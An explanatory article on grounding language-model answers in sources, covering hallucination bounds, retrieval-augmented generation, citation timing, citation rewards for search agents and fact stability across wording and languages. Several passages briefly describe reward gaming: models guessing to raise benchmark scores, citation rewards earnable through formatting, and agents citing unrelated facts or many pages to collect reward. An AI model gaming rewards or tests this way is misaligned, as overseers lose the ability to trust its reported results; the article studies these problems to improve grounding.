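# Grounding Language Model Answers in Authoritative Sources, and Handling Contested Facts

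## What does it mean to ground an answer in a source?

Grounding a language model's answer means making it depend on identifiable documents or records, so that a reader can check it against them. For example, a chatbot answering a question about tenancy law might work from the text of the statute and cite the section it relies on, whereas an answer from its training alone would give the reader no source to check. Citing sources is less straightforward for a language model than for a human writer, because the model can produce a correct answer without any document and can also attach a document to an answer it didn't get from that document.

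A language model is a program that uses the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that its developer sets in training. The developer first adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge body of text as well as it can, which is called pretraining. The developer then adjusts them further so that the model answers questions and follows instructions, which is called post-training.

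Parametric memory is what a model can state from its weights, without looking anything up. The weights contain no list of facts such as birthdays, and no dependable record of where a fact came from. An answer from parametric memory therefore has no source attached. If the model adds a reference, it predicts that text too, and may name a book that does not exist.

### Why fluent text can be false

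Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout their training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no such pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all plausible but wrong. Researchers call false output that looks true hallucination.

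Kalai and colleagues give the point a mathematical form. Take all the plausible statements on some matter and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then build a yes-or-no test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors from E. The model "accepts" an item when it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If the model misclassifies a share m of the items, the rate at which it generates errors is at least

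2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, a quantity that ordinary pretraining keeps small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. If nothing in the training text separates the right date from the others, m comes close to one half and the bound comes close to 1.

A simpler rule comes from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. On arbitrary facts of this kind, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. (Statisticians use the share of things seen once to estimate how much a sample has missed altogether.)

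This result is limited to models fresh from pretraining, and a model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors of this sort. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce falsehoods about facts that recur in the text, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Summarising several earlier experiments, *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models are more likely to invent facts about concepts that are rarer in the training text. It adds that law and medicine are full of rare terms.

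Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it remembers too little about a subject. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know, and developers tune their models to score well.

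Some tests now penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, collected 6,000 questions on 42 topics to measure both recall and the recognition of gaps. When their firm, Artificial Analysis (2025), launched the test that November, all but three models were likelier to give a false answer to a hard question than a correct one. The strongest models have improved a good deal since. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the edition of October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 67, which implies a wrong answer to about 12 questions in every 100. So on the questions it could not get right, it still answered wrongly more often than it held back. Gemini 4 Carbon is far more cautious: wrong answers make up only 4% of its responses that were not correct, and the rest were partial answers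 or refusals. (Scores from the two editions do not compare, since the firm took out questions that had become too easy.)

### An encyclopedia written from memory

A fixed set of questions tests only the subjects its writers chose. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) instead draws its subjects from what the models write. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, first wrote an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush without access to any documents. It then wrote an article on each suitable subject linked from that one, and continued in the same way from the new articles, producing about a million in all. Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek-V3 model produced about 120,000 each, and smaller runs brought the total to roughly 1.3 million.

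For the audit, Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles at random. Wikipedia had pages on 567 of the subjects. A second model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten single factual claims from each of these articles and compared them with the Wikipedia page. On average, the page supported 68.4% of the claims and refuted 1.2%, and the remaining 30.5% could not be verified.

A claim is false if the evidence contradicts it, and unverifiable if the evidence doesn't settle it either way. Suppose an article says a school was founded in 1920. Evidence that it was founded in 1850 refutes the claim. Evidence that mentions only that the school is in Paris and teaches art leaves the claim unverified, and the judge was told never to treat missing information as contradiction. A claim that can't be verified in one source may still be supported by another. Saeed and Razniewski's companion paper,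 *LLMPEDIA* (2026), traces ten claims from a page about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four and could not settle six, but a search of selected other websites supported five of those six. Results were less favourable over the whole random sample, where the selected websites left 42.8% of claims unverified, though the judge saw at most three web pages per subject.

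The unverified claims can be interpreted in more than one way. Between one and six links away from Vannevar Bush, the supported share fell from 94% to 56% and the unverifiable share rose from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share never passed 2%. In their main paper, Saeed and Razniewski interpret this as the model knowing things that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The companion paper is more cautious and allows that the claims may be either obscure knowledge or plausible invention. That caution seems right, because models are most likely to invent details about obscure subjects, and Wikipedia is least likely to contradict details such as an invented date in the life of a minor official. The 1.2% therefore gives little assurance that the rest is true.

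The figure is also rough. A human annotator who checked 99 of the judge's verdicts disagreed with about one in eight, which is too much disagreement to measure so small a share precisely. All three models are also well behind the strongest of late 2026, which this audit did not test. Even so, nearly a third of what a fluent and mostly accurate model wrote could not be checked against the most obvious reference work.

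### Truth, support, authority and use

Cited answers began as an attempt to give models a source of information besides their memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) describes a model connected to a searchable store of text. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, now means finding documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model before it answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021), from OpenAI, describes a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web and collect passages as references. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022), from DeepMind, introduced GopherCite, which backed each answer with a verbatim quotation.

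Retrieval does not produce citations by itself, so developers have to add them, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers. A reader may take a citation to guarantee more than it does. An answer can have four separate properties. It can be true. The cited page can support it, meaning that the page, read in context, states or implies it. The page can be authoritative, meaning that its position, method or record gives good reason to rely on it for this kind of claim. Finally, the model can have used the page to produce the answer.

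Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. Suppose someone asks when a town's bridge opened, and the true answer is 1904.

| What fails | The answer | The cited page | Where the model got the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1905 | The county's official register, which prints 1905 through a clerk's slip | The register |
| Support | 1904 | The register, which records only that building began in 1902 | The register's date, plus two years as a guess |
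| Authority | 1904 | An anonymous forum post, which gives 1904 without a source | The forum post |
| Use | 1904 | The register, which gives 1904 | Parametric memory; the citation came afterwards |

Researchers have mostly measured support because it is practical to judge. Nakano and colleagues note that judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, and that people agree more often about support than about truth. They also warn that training on these judgements rewards a model for choosing references the judges will find convincing, whether or not those references are fair, and that citations make an answer look more authoritative than it may be. For example, when asked whether wishing for something brings success, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and quoted an unreliable website as support.

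Menick and colleagues found a large gap between how often GopherCite's answers were supported by their sources and how often they were true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to invite common misconceptions, human raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Strictly, that page only supports a claim about advertising, so part of the gap comes from raters who judged support too generously. The gap may also be smaller for ordinary questions or for models newer than GopherCite, which dates from 2022. But GopherCite also had no safeguard against bad sources, since it relied on whatever pages Google returned.

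Use is the hardest of the four to see. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about Germany's capital in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model may find "Berlin" in a retrieved document and cite it, or produce "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document that agrees. The two answers look identical. They call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The difference matters when the document changes. If a legislature amends a statute, an answer that depends on the text should change too, while an answer from memory will not.

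To look for unfaithful citations, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases that the model Command R+ had already cited, typically two to four tokens long, and pasted them into other documents where they meant nothing. They then repeated the same questions. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had previously left uncited. Evidently the matching words led the model to cite documents whose content did not justify it. Because the test was designed to provoke such citations and covered only one model from 2024, the 57% is not an estimate of how often citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

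### Facts, interpretations and value judgements

All of this concerns statements that a document could in principle confirm, but an answer may also contain interpretations and value judgements. The statement that the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands in 1621 is a factual claim, which can be checked against records. The statement that the conquest turned a trading company into a colonial state is an interpretation. It selects and connects facts to explain their significance, and two historians with the same archive may disagree about it. The statement that the company's directors deserve more blame than the governor who led the expedition is a value judgement, because it depends on a standard of blame as well as on what happened.

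For the factual claim, a source can provide evidence that it is true. For the interpretation, a source can show who argues for it and from what evidence, and an honest citation makes clear that the reading is that historian's. For the value judgement, a source can establish that someone holds it and can correct factual errors behind it, but no source can settle the judgement itself the way a register settles a date.

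Measures of accuracy mostly leave out the second and third kinds. The LLMpedia judge was instructed to skip opinions when it extracted claims. Saeed and Razniewski also had their three models write about Dutch colonisation in a left-leaning, a neutral and a conservative voice. The left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per thousand words than the conservative ones, which tended to use the language of development. Yet among the claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, the share it supported differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two voices of the same model on the same topic. An answer can thus have a sound citation for every date and still present one side's reading of the events.

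## How does a system tie its answer to documents?

Before a system can answer questions from documents, its developers split the documents into passages and build an index for finding them. When a question arrives, the system may rewrite it as a search query. It then retrieves passages, reorders them and gives the best few to a language model, which writes the answer. The system can choose its citations before, while or after the model writes the answer. The timing affects how often the cited passages support the claims, and whether the model used those passages at all.

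### Finding the passages

Developers split documents because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and because a paragraph is easier for a reader to check than a book. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues split Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. Splitting at a fixed length can separate a rule from its exception. If a statute gives tenants a right in one sentence and excludes lodgers in the next, the cut may fall between the two, and a system that finds only the first passage will answer that the right applies to lodgers.

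An index lets the system find passages without reading all of them for every question. A keyword index records which passages contain each word. BM25, the standard formula for ranking the matches, scores a passage higher for matching a rare word in the question than a common one, adds less for each further repetition of a word, and adjusts for the passage's length. An embedding index stores a list of numbers for each passage. The list is computed by an encoder, a neural network trained to give similar lists to a question and a passage that answers it. The system encodes the question too, then looks for the passages whose lists have the largest dot product with the question's list. The dot product is the sum of the results when the numbers in matching positions are multiplied together.

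Embeddings can match "When did the crossing open?" with a passage about the inauguration of a bridge, even though they share almost no words. Keywords work better for names, case numbers and section numbers, where a near match is wrong. The results of Lewis and colleagues fit this pattern. One version of their system answered 31.8% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, correctly with keyword retrieval and 44.0% with embeddings. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify against Wikipedia, keyword retrieval did slightly better, at 75.1% to 74.5%, perhaps because the claims are full of names. Many systems now run both searches and merge the results.

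A user's message may be a poor search query. For example, "And when did it open?" makes sense only after an earlier question about a bridge, so a language model first rewrites it to name the bridge. The rewrite can leave out a condition the user set, such as that the law must be the one in force in 2015. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report on a September 2025 seminar of 39 researchers, Hagen, Mothe and colleagues point out that no finite query can convey everything about what the user needs. They add that engineers designed search engines for people, who read a ranked list from the top. Language models may need something different, and some experiments suggest that they do better when irrelevant passages come first.

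Retrieval has to be fast, so the system compares the question with lists of numbers that it computed in advance. A reranker is a slower model that reads the question together with each passage and scores the pair. It can detect that a passage names the right bridge but gives its demolition date instead of the date the question asks for. Hagen and colleagues cite rough estimates that a neural reranker needs about 100,000 times as much energy per query as BM25, so systems rerank only the passages at the top of the retriever's list. Reranking cannot recover a passage that the retriever missed.

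### The original formula

In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the retriever's scores also determine how much each passage counts. Write x for the question, y for a possible answer and z for a retrieved passage. The probability of the answer is

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z), summed over the retrieved passages z

where p(z|x) is the weight of a passage given the question, and p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model gives the answer y after reading the question and that one passage. To get the weights, the system raises e to the power of each passage's score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

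Suppose the question is again when a town's bridge opened, and the retriever returns three passages with illustrative scores of 2, 1 and 0. The county register gives 1904 and a newspaper article gives 1905. A walking guide mentions the bridge without a date, so for that passage the model has to rely on parametric memory.

| Passage | Score | Weight p(z\|x) | Probability of "1904" given the passage | Product |
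|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 2 | 0.665 | 0.9 | 0.599 |
| Newspaper | 1 | 0.245 | 0.2 | 0.049 |
| Walking guide | 0 | 0.090 | 0.4 | 0.036 |

The products add up to 0.68 for 1904. If the probabilities for 1905 are 0.05, 0.7 and 0.1 across the three passages, its products add up to 0.21, and the system answers 1904. If only the scores of the register and the newspaper are swapped, the totals become 0.39 for 1904 and 0.49 for 1905. The system then gives the wrong year, although it still has the register and the model reads it as well as before.

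The formula also shows where an answer came from. In the table, the register accounts for 0.599 of 0.684, or 88%. Lewis and colleagues examined such shares word by word, using a variant that reweighs the passages for each piece of text. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, a passage about *The Sun Also Rises* dominated at the start of the title, but after the first word no passage stood out. The underlying model could complete the title from "The Sun" without any passage, so the passage had prompted the model's memory, which supplied the rest of the title.

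The researchers also swapped the documents to see whether the answers would change with them. They listed 82 world leaders' posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each. With Wikipedia from the matching year, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With Wikipedia from the wrong year, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly. But when no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Some of those passages may have held clues, but citing them would hardly have satisfied a reader. The system used BART, a model with 400 million parameters, and current models can state far more from memory.

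Most systems today paste the retrieved passages into the prompt one after another, and the model writes a single answer from all of them. This lets the model combine passages freely, but without the weighted sum, there are no weights to show how much each passage contributed.

### Citing during, after or before writing

A model can cite while it writes if it is given numbered passages and told to put the right number after each statement. It predicts these numbers the same way it predicts words. This takes only one pass, but the result depends on how well the model follows the instruction. In post-hoc citation, the model writes a draft without citations, and a second step looks for a passage to match each statement. This works with models that haven't been trained to cite, though the second step takes extra computation, as *C²-Cite* (2026) notes. Some post-hoc systems also correct the draft.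 RARR, one of the systems that Schreieder and colleagues describe, checks the draft against the evidence it finds and revises it where necessary. However, a citation added afterwards cannot be faithful unless the model also had the document while drafting.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, for nearly all the systems. It used four datasets: ALCE (general questions), LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents), REASONS (sentences from scientific papers that need a reference) and FEVER. Each item comes with a list of the right citations. "Correctness" is the harmonic mean of the share of the system's citations that are on the list and the share of the list that the system cited. "Coverage" is the share of the listed citations that appear in the response. Neither directly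 measures whether a cited source supports the claim it is attached to.

The table gives correctness first and coverage second, in per cent. The first two columns compare plain retrieval systems, and the last two more elaborate ones. CoT Citation reasons step by step as it writes and cites, while CEG drafts an answer and then repeatedly retrieves and checks evidence for it.

| Dataset | Plain retrieval, citing while writing | Plain retrieval, citing afterwards | CoT Citation (while writing) | CEG (afterwards) |
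|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 32 / 34 | 34 / 62 | 21 / 37 | 42 / 75 |
| LongBench-Cite | 17 / 58 | 9 / 78 | 12 / 65 | 12 / 78 |
| REASONS | 28 / 80 | 27 / 81 | 27 / 97 | 26 / 99 |
| FEVER | 77 / 70 | 67 / 75 | 94 / 27 | 77 / 74 |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage in every pair. With plain retrieval, it also lowered correctness on every dataset except ALCE, though by only a point on REASONS. The trade-off is sharpest on FEVER, where every citation from CoT Citation was on the list but coverage was only 27%. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses, where a reader wants to see all the relevant sources, and citing while writing for strictly checking single claims. Two expert annotators checked samples by hand. They found every claim properly backed in 78% of the post-hoc answers and 69% of the answers that cited while writing. They found invented or out-of-collection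 citations in 37% of the post-hoc answers and 41% of the others.

The recommendation needs stronger evidence. The paper defines recall and coverage almost identically, yet CoT Citation scores 88% on one and 27% on the other for FEVER, so it is hard to know what coverage measures. Saxena and colleagues also conclude that retrieval improves citation on all four datasets, but on ALCE their post-hoc system scored 88% for correctness without retrieval and 34% with it. Even if it outperforms the alternatives, a method that invents citations in more than a third of answers is not ready for high-stakes use. A stronger model would probably do better, but the comparison didn't include one.

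A citation can also point to the right document but the wrong passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two newer but still small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, to follow each claim with a document's identifier and a verbatim quotation. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, Qwen3-8B scored 34 out of 100 for picking the right documents but only 13 for the right passages. Restricting the model, while it quotes, to words that continue a real passage in the document raised the passage score to 55. Letting it quote freely and then replacing each inexact quotation with the most similar text in the document raised the score to 62.

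The gains were smaller elsewhere, and on biomedical questions the replacement method lowered Gemma's passage score from 29 to 21. Document position also mattered, with 82% of the citations for the biomedical questions going to the first two of five documents. A verbatim quotation proves only that the words are in the source. Matching by similarity can match a claim to a passage that says something different, since "the bridge closed in 1904" looks very like "the bridge opened in 1904".

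Another approach is to choose the quotations before writing anything. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had an early Gemini model copy out the relevant passages, sort them into groups, and then write the answer one sentence at a time, using one group for each sentence. That group automatically becomes the sentence's citation. For long answers to questions, human raters found 94.4% of this method's sentences fully supported, against 87.6% for a system that cited whole documents while writing, and they needed 35 seconds instead of 59 to check an answer.

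For summaries of several documents, checking was again about twice as fast, but only 79.9% of the quote-first sentences had full support, compared with 89.3% of the sentences that cited whole documents. The gap is partly due to the comparison itself, since a whole document is more likely than a short quotation to contain the support a sentence needs. Of the 109 sentences without full support, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often right next to the quoted words. The model had evidently taken them from the surrounding text while writing. Quoting first therefore makes the model much more likely to use the cited passage, but does not stop it from adding other material. It is also slower, since each answer takes several calls to the model.

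### Training a model to cite

Most systems instruct a model to cite sources without training it to do so. Schreieder and colleagues found that only 45% of the studies they surveyed trained the model for this task. One training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

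GopherCite, a model from Menick and colleagues, wrote its quotations in a special format so that a program could ensure they were verbatim. People judged whether the quotations supported the answers, and a second model learned to predict those judgements. Its predictions served as the reward in training and were later used to pick the best of several candidate answers. If even the best one scored poorly, GopherCite could decline to answer.

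Developers now often use a language model to judge whether citations support an answer, so the judge's instructions matter. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a statement counts as "fully supported" if most of its information comes from the cited passage, so a sentence with four supported details and one invented date could pass. Format also makes up 40% of the citation reward, so a model can earn a good part of the reward by formatting its citations correctly.

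### Agents that search repeatedly

A single search is often not enough. To find out when the architect of a bridge died, a system must first find out who the architect was. Research agents handle such questions by searching repeatedly. The model writes a query, reads the results and chooses what to do next. The agents in *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) have three tools. The search tool returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The open tool shows the beginning of a page, and the find tool returns the text around a keyword. The loop ends when the model writes an answer with citations.

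The simplest reward for such an agent depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists several refinements, with different effects on grounding. One method, IKEA, rewards a correct answer more when the model made fewer searches. That saves money, but it favours answers from parametric memory, which is the opposite of grounding. Another, R-Search, rewards the agent for the evidence it collects. A model answers the question from that evidence, and the reward depends on how well its answer matches the reference.

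Zhang and colleagues reward the whole chain of evidence. They break each training question into the separate facts that a full solution must establish. A fact counts only if the agent's response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts connect it to the final answer. The reward is

R = 0.7 · A + 0.3 · A · S

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the share of facts that count, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at the same question. A correct answer with half as many facts as the best attempt earns 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent documented it.

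Each part of the rule closes a loophole. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that facts connect to the answer, agents collected people and places that matched individual facts but were unrelated to the question. The judge looks at no more than 20 cited pages, to stop agents from citing every page they find. When wrong answers could earn reward for their evidence, a small agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%.

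Rewarding an agent only for correct answers can teach it to check its answers less. The clearest evidence comes from an agent built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, tested on a subset of BrowseComp with about ten facts per question. Before reinforcement learning, it cited 3.8 pages and supported 6.2 facts on average. Training that rewarded only correct answers reduced these to 3.5 pages and 5.3 facts, while training with the citation reward raised them to 4.3 pages and 6.6 facts. When the agent could read at length, its accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 20.5% to 18.9% without the citation reward and rose to 24.8% with it.

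Even after the better training, about a third of the facts lacked support. The judge also compared each fact with all the cited pages together, so an agent could earn full reward even if its citations were attached to the wrong sentences. The reward did not depend on whether the pages were trustworthy.

### Grounding in structured records

Some facts, such as a company's registered address or the date a law came into force, are stored in databases. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, for example (Mill Bridge, opened in, 1904). To use such records, a language model translates the user's question into a query language such as SQL for tables or SPARQL for graphs. The database runs the query, and the model writes the answer from the result. The citation can then point to a single triple or table cell.

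Records have a clear advantage over text passages when the answer depends on a complete set. If a user asks how many of a county's bridges opened before 1910, a text retriever might return five passages about old bridges, and the model would count only the bridges in those passages, whereas a database query would count every matching bridge in the records. Records are also better for finding the largest or latest of something, or who held an office on a particular day. A missing entry can be informative too. If a complete register of companies has no entry for a firm, the firm is not registered, whereas a failed text search may only mean that the search was poor.

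Text is a better source than a database for reasons, exceptions and circumstances. A court database may record that a higher court reversed a judgment, but the grounds appear only in the opinion. Translating a question into a database query can also go wrong. If someone asks when a structure opened and the query uses the column for the start of construction, it will run without an error and return the wrong year from an official record. It therefore helps to show the reader the query along with the record.

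The argument for using records is based more on how databases work than on tests of cited answers. Schreieder and colleagues report that 96% of the studies in their survey cite text, and few cite graphs or tables.

### Where errors enter

A wrong or badly cited answer can come from any stage, and each kind of failure calls for a different check. For the question about the bridge, the failures might look like this:

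| Stage | What goes wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The register is missing or misprints the year | Compare it with an independent record |
| Splitting | "It opened in 1904" lands in a different passage from the bridge's name | Read the neighbouring passages |
| Query | The rewritten query names another bridge | Read the query |
| Retrieval | The register is in the index but not in the results | Search for the register by name |
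| Reranking | The register drops below the cut-off | Compare the lists before and after |
| Generation | The model has the register but writes 1905 | Give it the register alone and ask again |
| Citation | The answer is 1904, but the citation points to the newspaper | Read the cited passage |

Hagen and colleagues point out that if the only signal in automatic training is a wrong final answer, it is hard to tell whether the retriever found the wrong documents or the model misused the right ones. This makes it difficult to train the two together. A developer can check manually by giving the model the right passage. If the answer is still wrong, the fault is in generation.

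A right answer can also hide a failure, because the model may have answered from memory after the retrieval went wrong, or ignored a good passage that it then cited. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests for this by changing a value that the model had reported, such as a year, and checking which value the model repeats. Small models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered without using the supplied text in 1.2% to 15.7% of cases. That is well below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues reached when they set out to provoke unfaithful citations. However, errors in procedure can change such measurements considerably. In *Cited but Unused*, correcting a leak in the procedure lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset from 16.2% to 2.4%.

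## Can well-documented facts be made stable inside the model?

Even a system with a good document collection relies on parametric memory to fill gaps in the retrieved passages and to detect passages that look wrong, and many small models run without retrieval. Memory should at least be dependable for settled facts, meaning claims that the available evidence establishes and that competent, independent inquirers accept. A fact is stable in a model if the model answers correctly however the user words the question, answers related questions consistently, does both in other languages, and keeps to the answer when the prompt contains misleading text. Developers can train for each of these, but the same methods can also make false claims hard to dislodge.

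### Why one confident answer proves little

A common way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answer repeats. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that consistent answers can still be easy to change. The researchers collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from 2025, answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading text to the prompts, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until simulated speakers in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis.

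Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change a model's answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased questions automatically and discarded any version that changed the meaning. They turned off the randomness in the 13 models they tested, so that only the wording could alter an answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. These figures are close because gains and losses mostly cancelled out, but GPT-4.1's result depended on the wording for 29.7% of the questions. For example, it might answer one version correctly and another wrongly or not at all.

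In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that phrasing had no significant effect. The two results are compatible because they compared overall score distributions, which can match even when individual answers flip. Their main finding is that strong models store far more facts than they can reliably produce. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the fact. By this measure, the strongest models had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts.

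To count as knowing a fact, a model had to answer four questions about it without that text, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). The strongest models failed this test on 26–34% of the facts when they answered immediately, and on 11–12% when they could reason first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of those, against 84.6% for the most-read fifth. Models released since may do better, but the main problem for this generation was recalling facts they had already stored.

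### Measuring a belief by its neighbours

Xu and colleagues propose testing a fact together with the facts around it. They assembled 2,000 facts that don't change over time, each with about eight neighbours, such as things one would need to know first, things that follow from the fact, and related topics. The model answers each question several times, and its score for the fact is

S = p₀ · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

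where p₀ is the share of right answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m neighbours. Suppose a model always gives the right opening year for a bridge. If it answers four neighbouring questions correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, the score is 0.77. If the shares are 50%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the score is 0.25, although the model looks equally sure of the year in both cases.

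The researchers then tried to mislead the models in two ways. In the first, simulated speakers gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong person or thing. In the second, the misleading text came from a source of low, medium or high standing, ranging from friends to academic papers. The researchers tested four open models with about 30 billion parameters and compared only facts that each model had answered with perfect consistency. The simulated speakers reduced accuracy by 23–29% on roughly the third of these facts with the lowest neighbour scores, and by 11–19% on roughly the third with the highest. Asking a model to reconsider its answer reduced the losses in nearly every setting, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes increased them. The gap between the two groups of facts was about the same in larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 72 billion parameters.

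The training method that Xu and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Train the model on many paraphrases of a question and its answer, until it usually gets the fact right.
2. Make two copies. Freeze one as the teacher, and keep training the other as the student.
3. Give the teacher the question alone, and give the student the same question after some added text, either about neighbouring facts or unrelated. Adjust the student until its answer probabilities match the teacher's.

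In a test on 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B didn't know, training on paraphrases alone brought its accuracy to 92.4%, but only 30.9% under pressure. With the full method, accuracy was 93.0%, and 60.6% under pressure. The gain under pressure is large, but the test covers few facts and only one model, from 2024.

### The same fact in another language

Agreement between languages is a poor measure by itself, because a model can give the same wrong answer in both English and Korean. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore considers only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measures what share it also judges correctly in the other language.

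Many tests are also weak because they only check whether a model recognises true statements. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models reject false ones. They took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object with a random item or a plausible one. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the true and false versions into 20,000 sentences in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese. Five models then judged each sentence true or false.

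The table shows three of them on the true statements and on those with a plausible but wrong subject.

| Model | German: true accepted | German: false rejected | Korean: true accepted | Korean: false rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 56% | 88% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43% | 70% | 22% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% | 67% | 85% |

Llama did slightly better on true statements in Korean than in German, but much of its success in Korean came from a tendency to answer "true", since it also accepted 71% of these false Korean statements. Qwen3-14B tended to answer "false". Gemini's results were fairly even across languages, although it may have had an advantage because it wrote the sentences. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean, but Mistral Nemo had a similar, smaller gap even though it does support Korean, according to Park and colleagues. Some of the plausible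 "false" statements may be true, because a statement counted as false if it wasn't in Wikidata, which is incomplete.

A model often has a fact stored but can't retrieve it in the language of the question. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, on facts about subjects with a Wikipedia article in only one of the tested languages. They told the models to consider where the fact came from, choose a language to answer in, and translate the answer back. This raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 6 for reasoning in the language of the question.

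Training for consistency has had modest results so far. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. At first it chose the right answer in all 12 for only 5.3% of the facts. The best method for consistency, which brings a model's answer probabilities in different languages closer together, raised this to 11.8% but did nothing for questions without answer options. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for getting all 12 languages right improved open-ended answers by about 9 points, but raised the all-languages share only to 7.7%. (On disputed questions, answers may also differ because the training texts in each language favour different accounts.)

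### Giving reliable sources more influence

Pretraining normally treats a statute and a forum joke the same way. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models see most of this text without source labels, so they can tell sources apart mainly by style. Developers can try to change this by weighting the text (showing the model more from reliable sources) or by labelling it.

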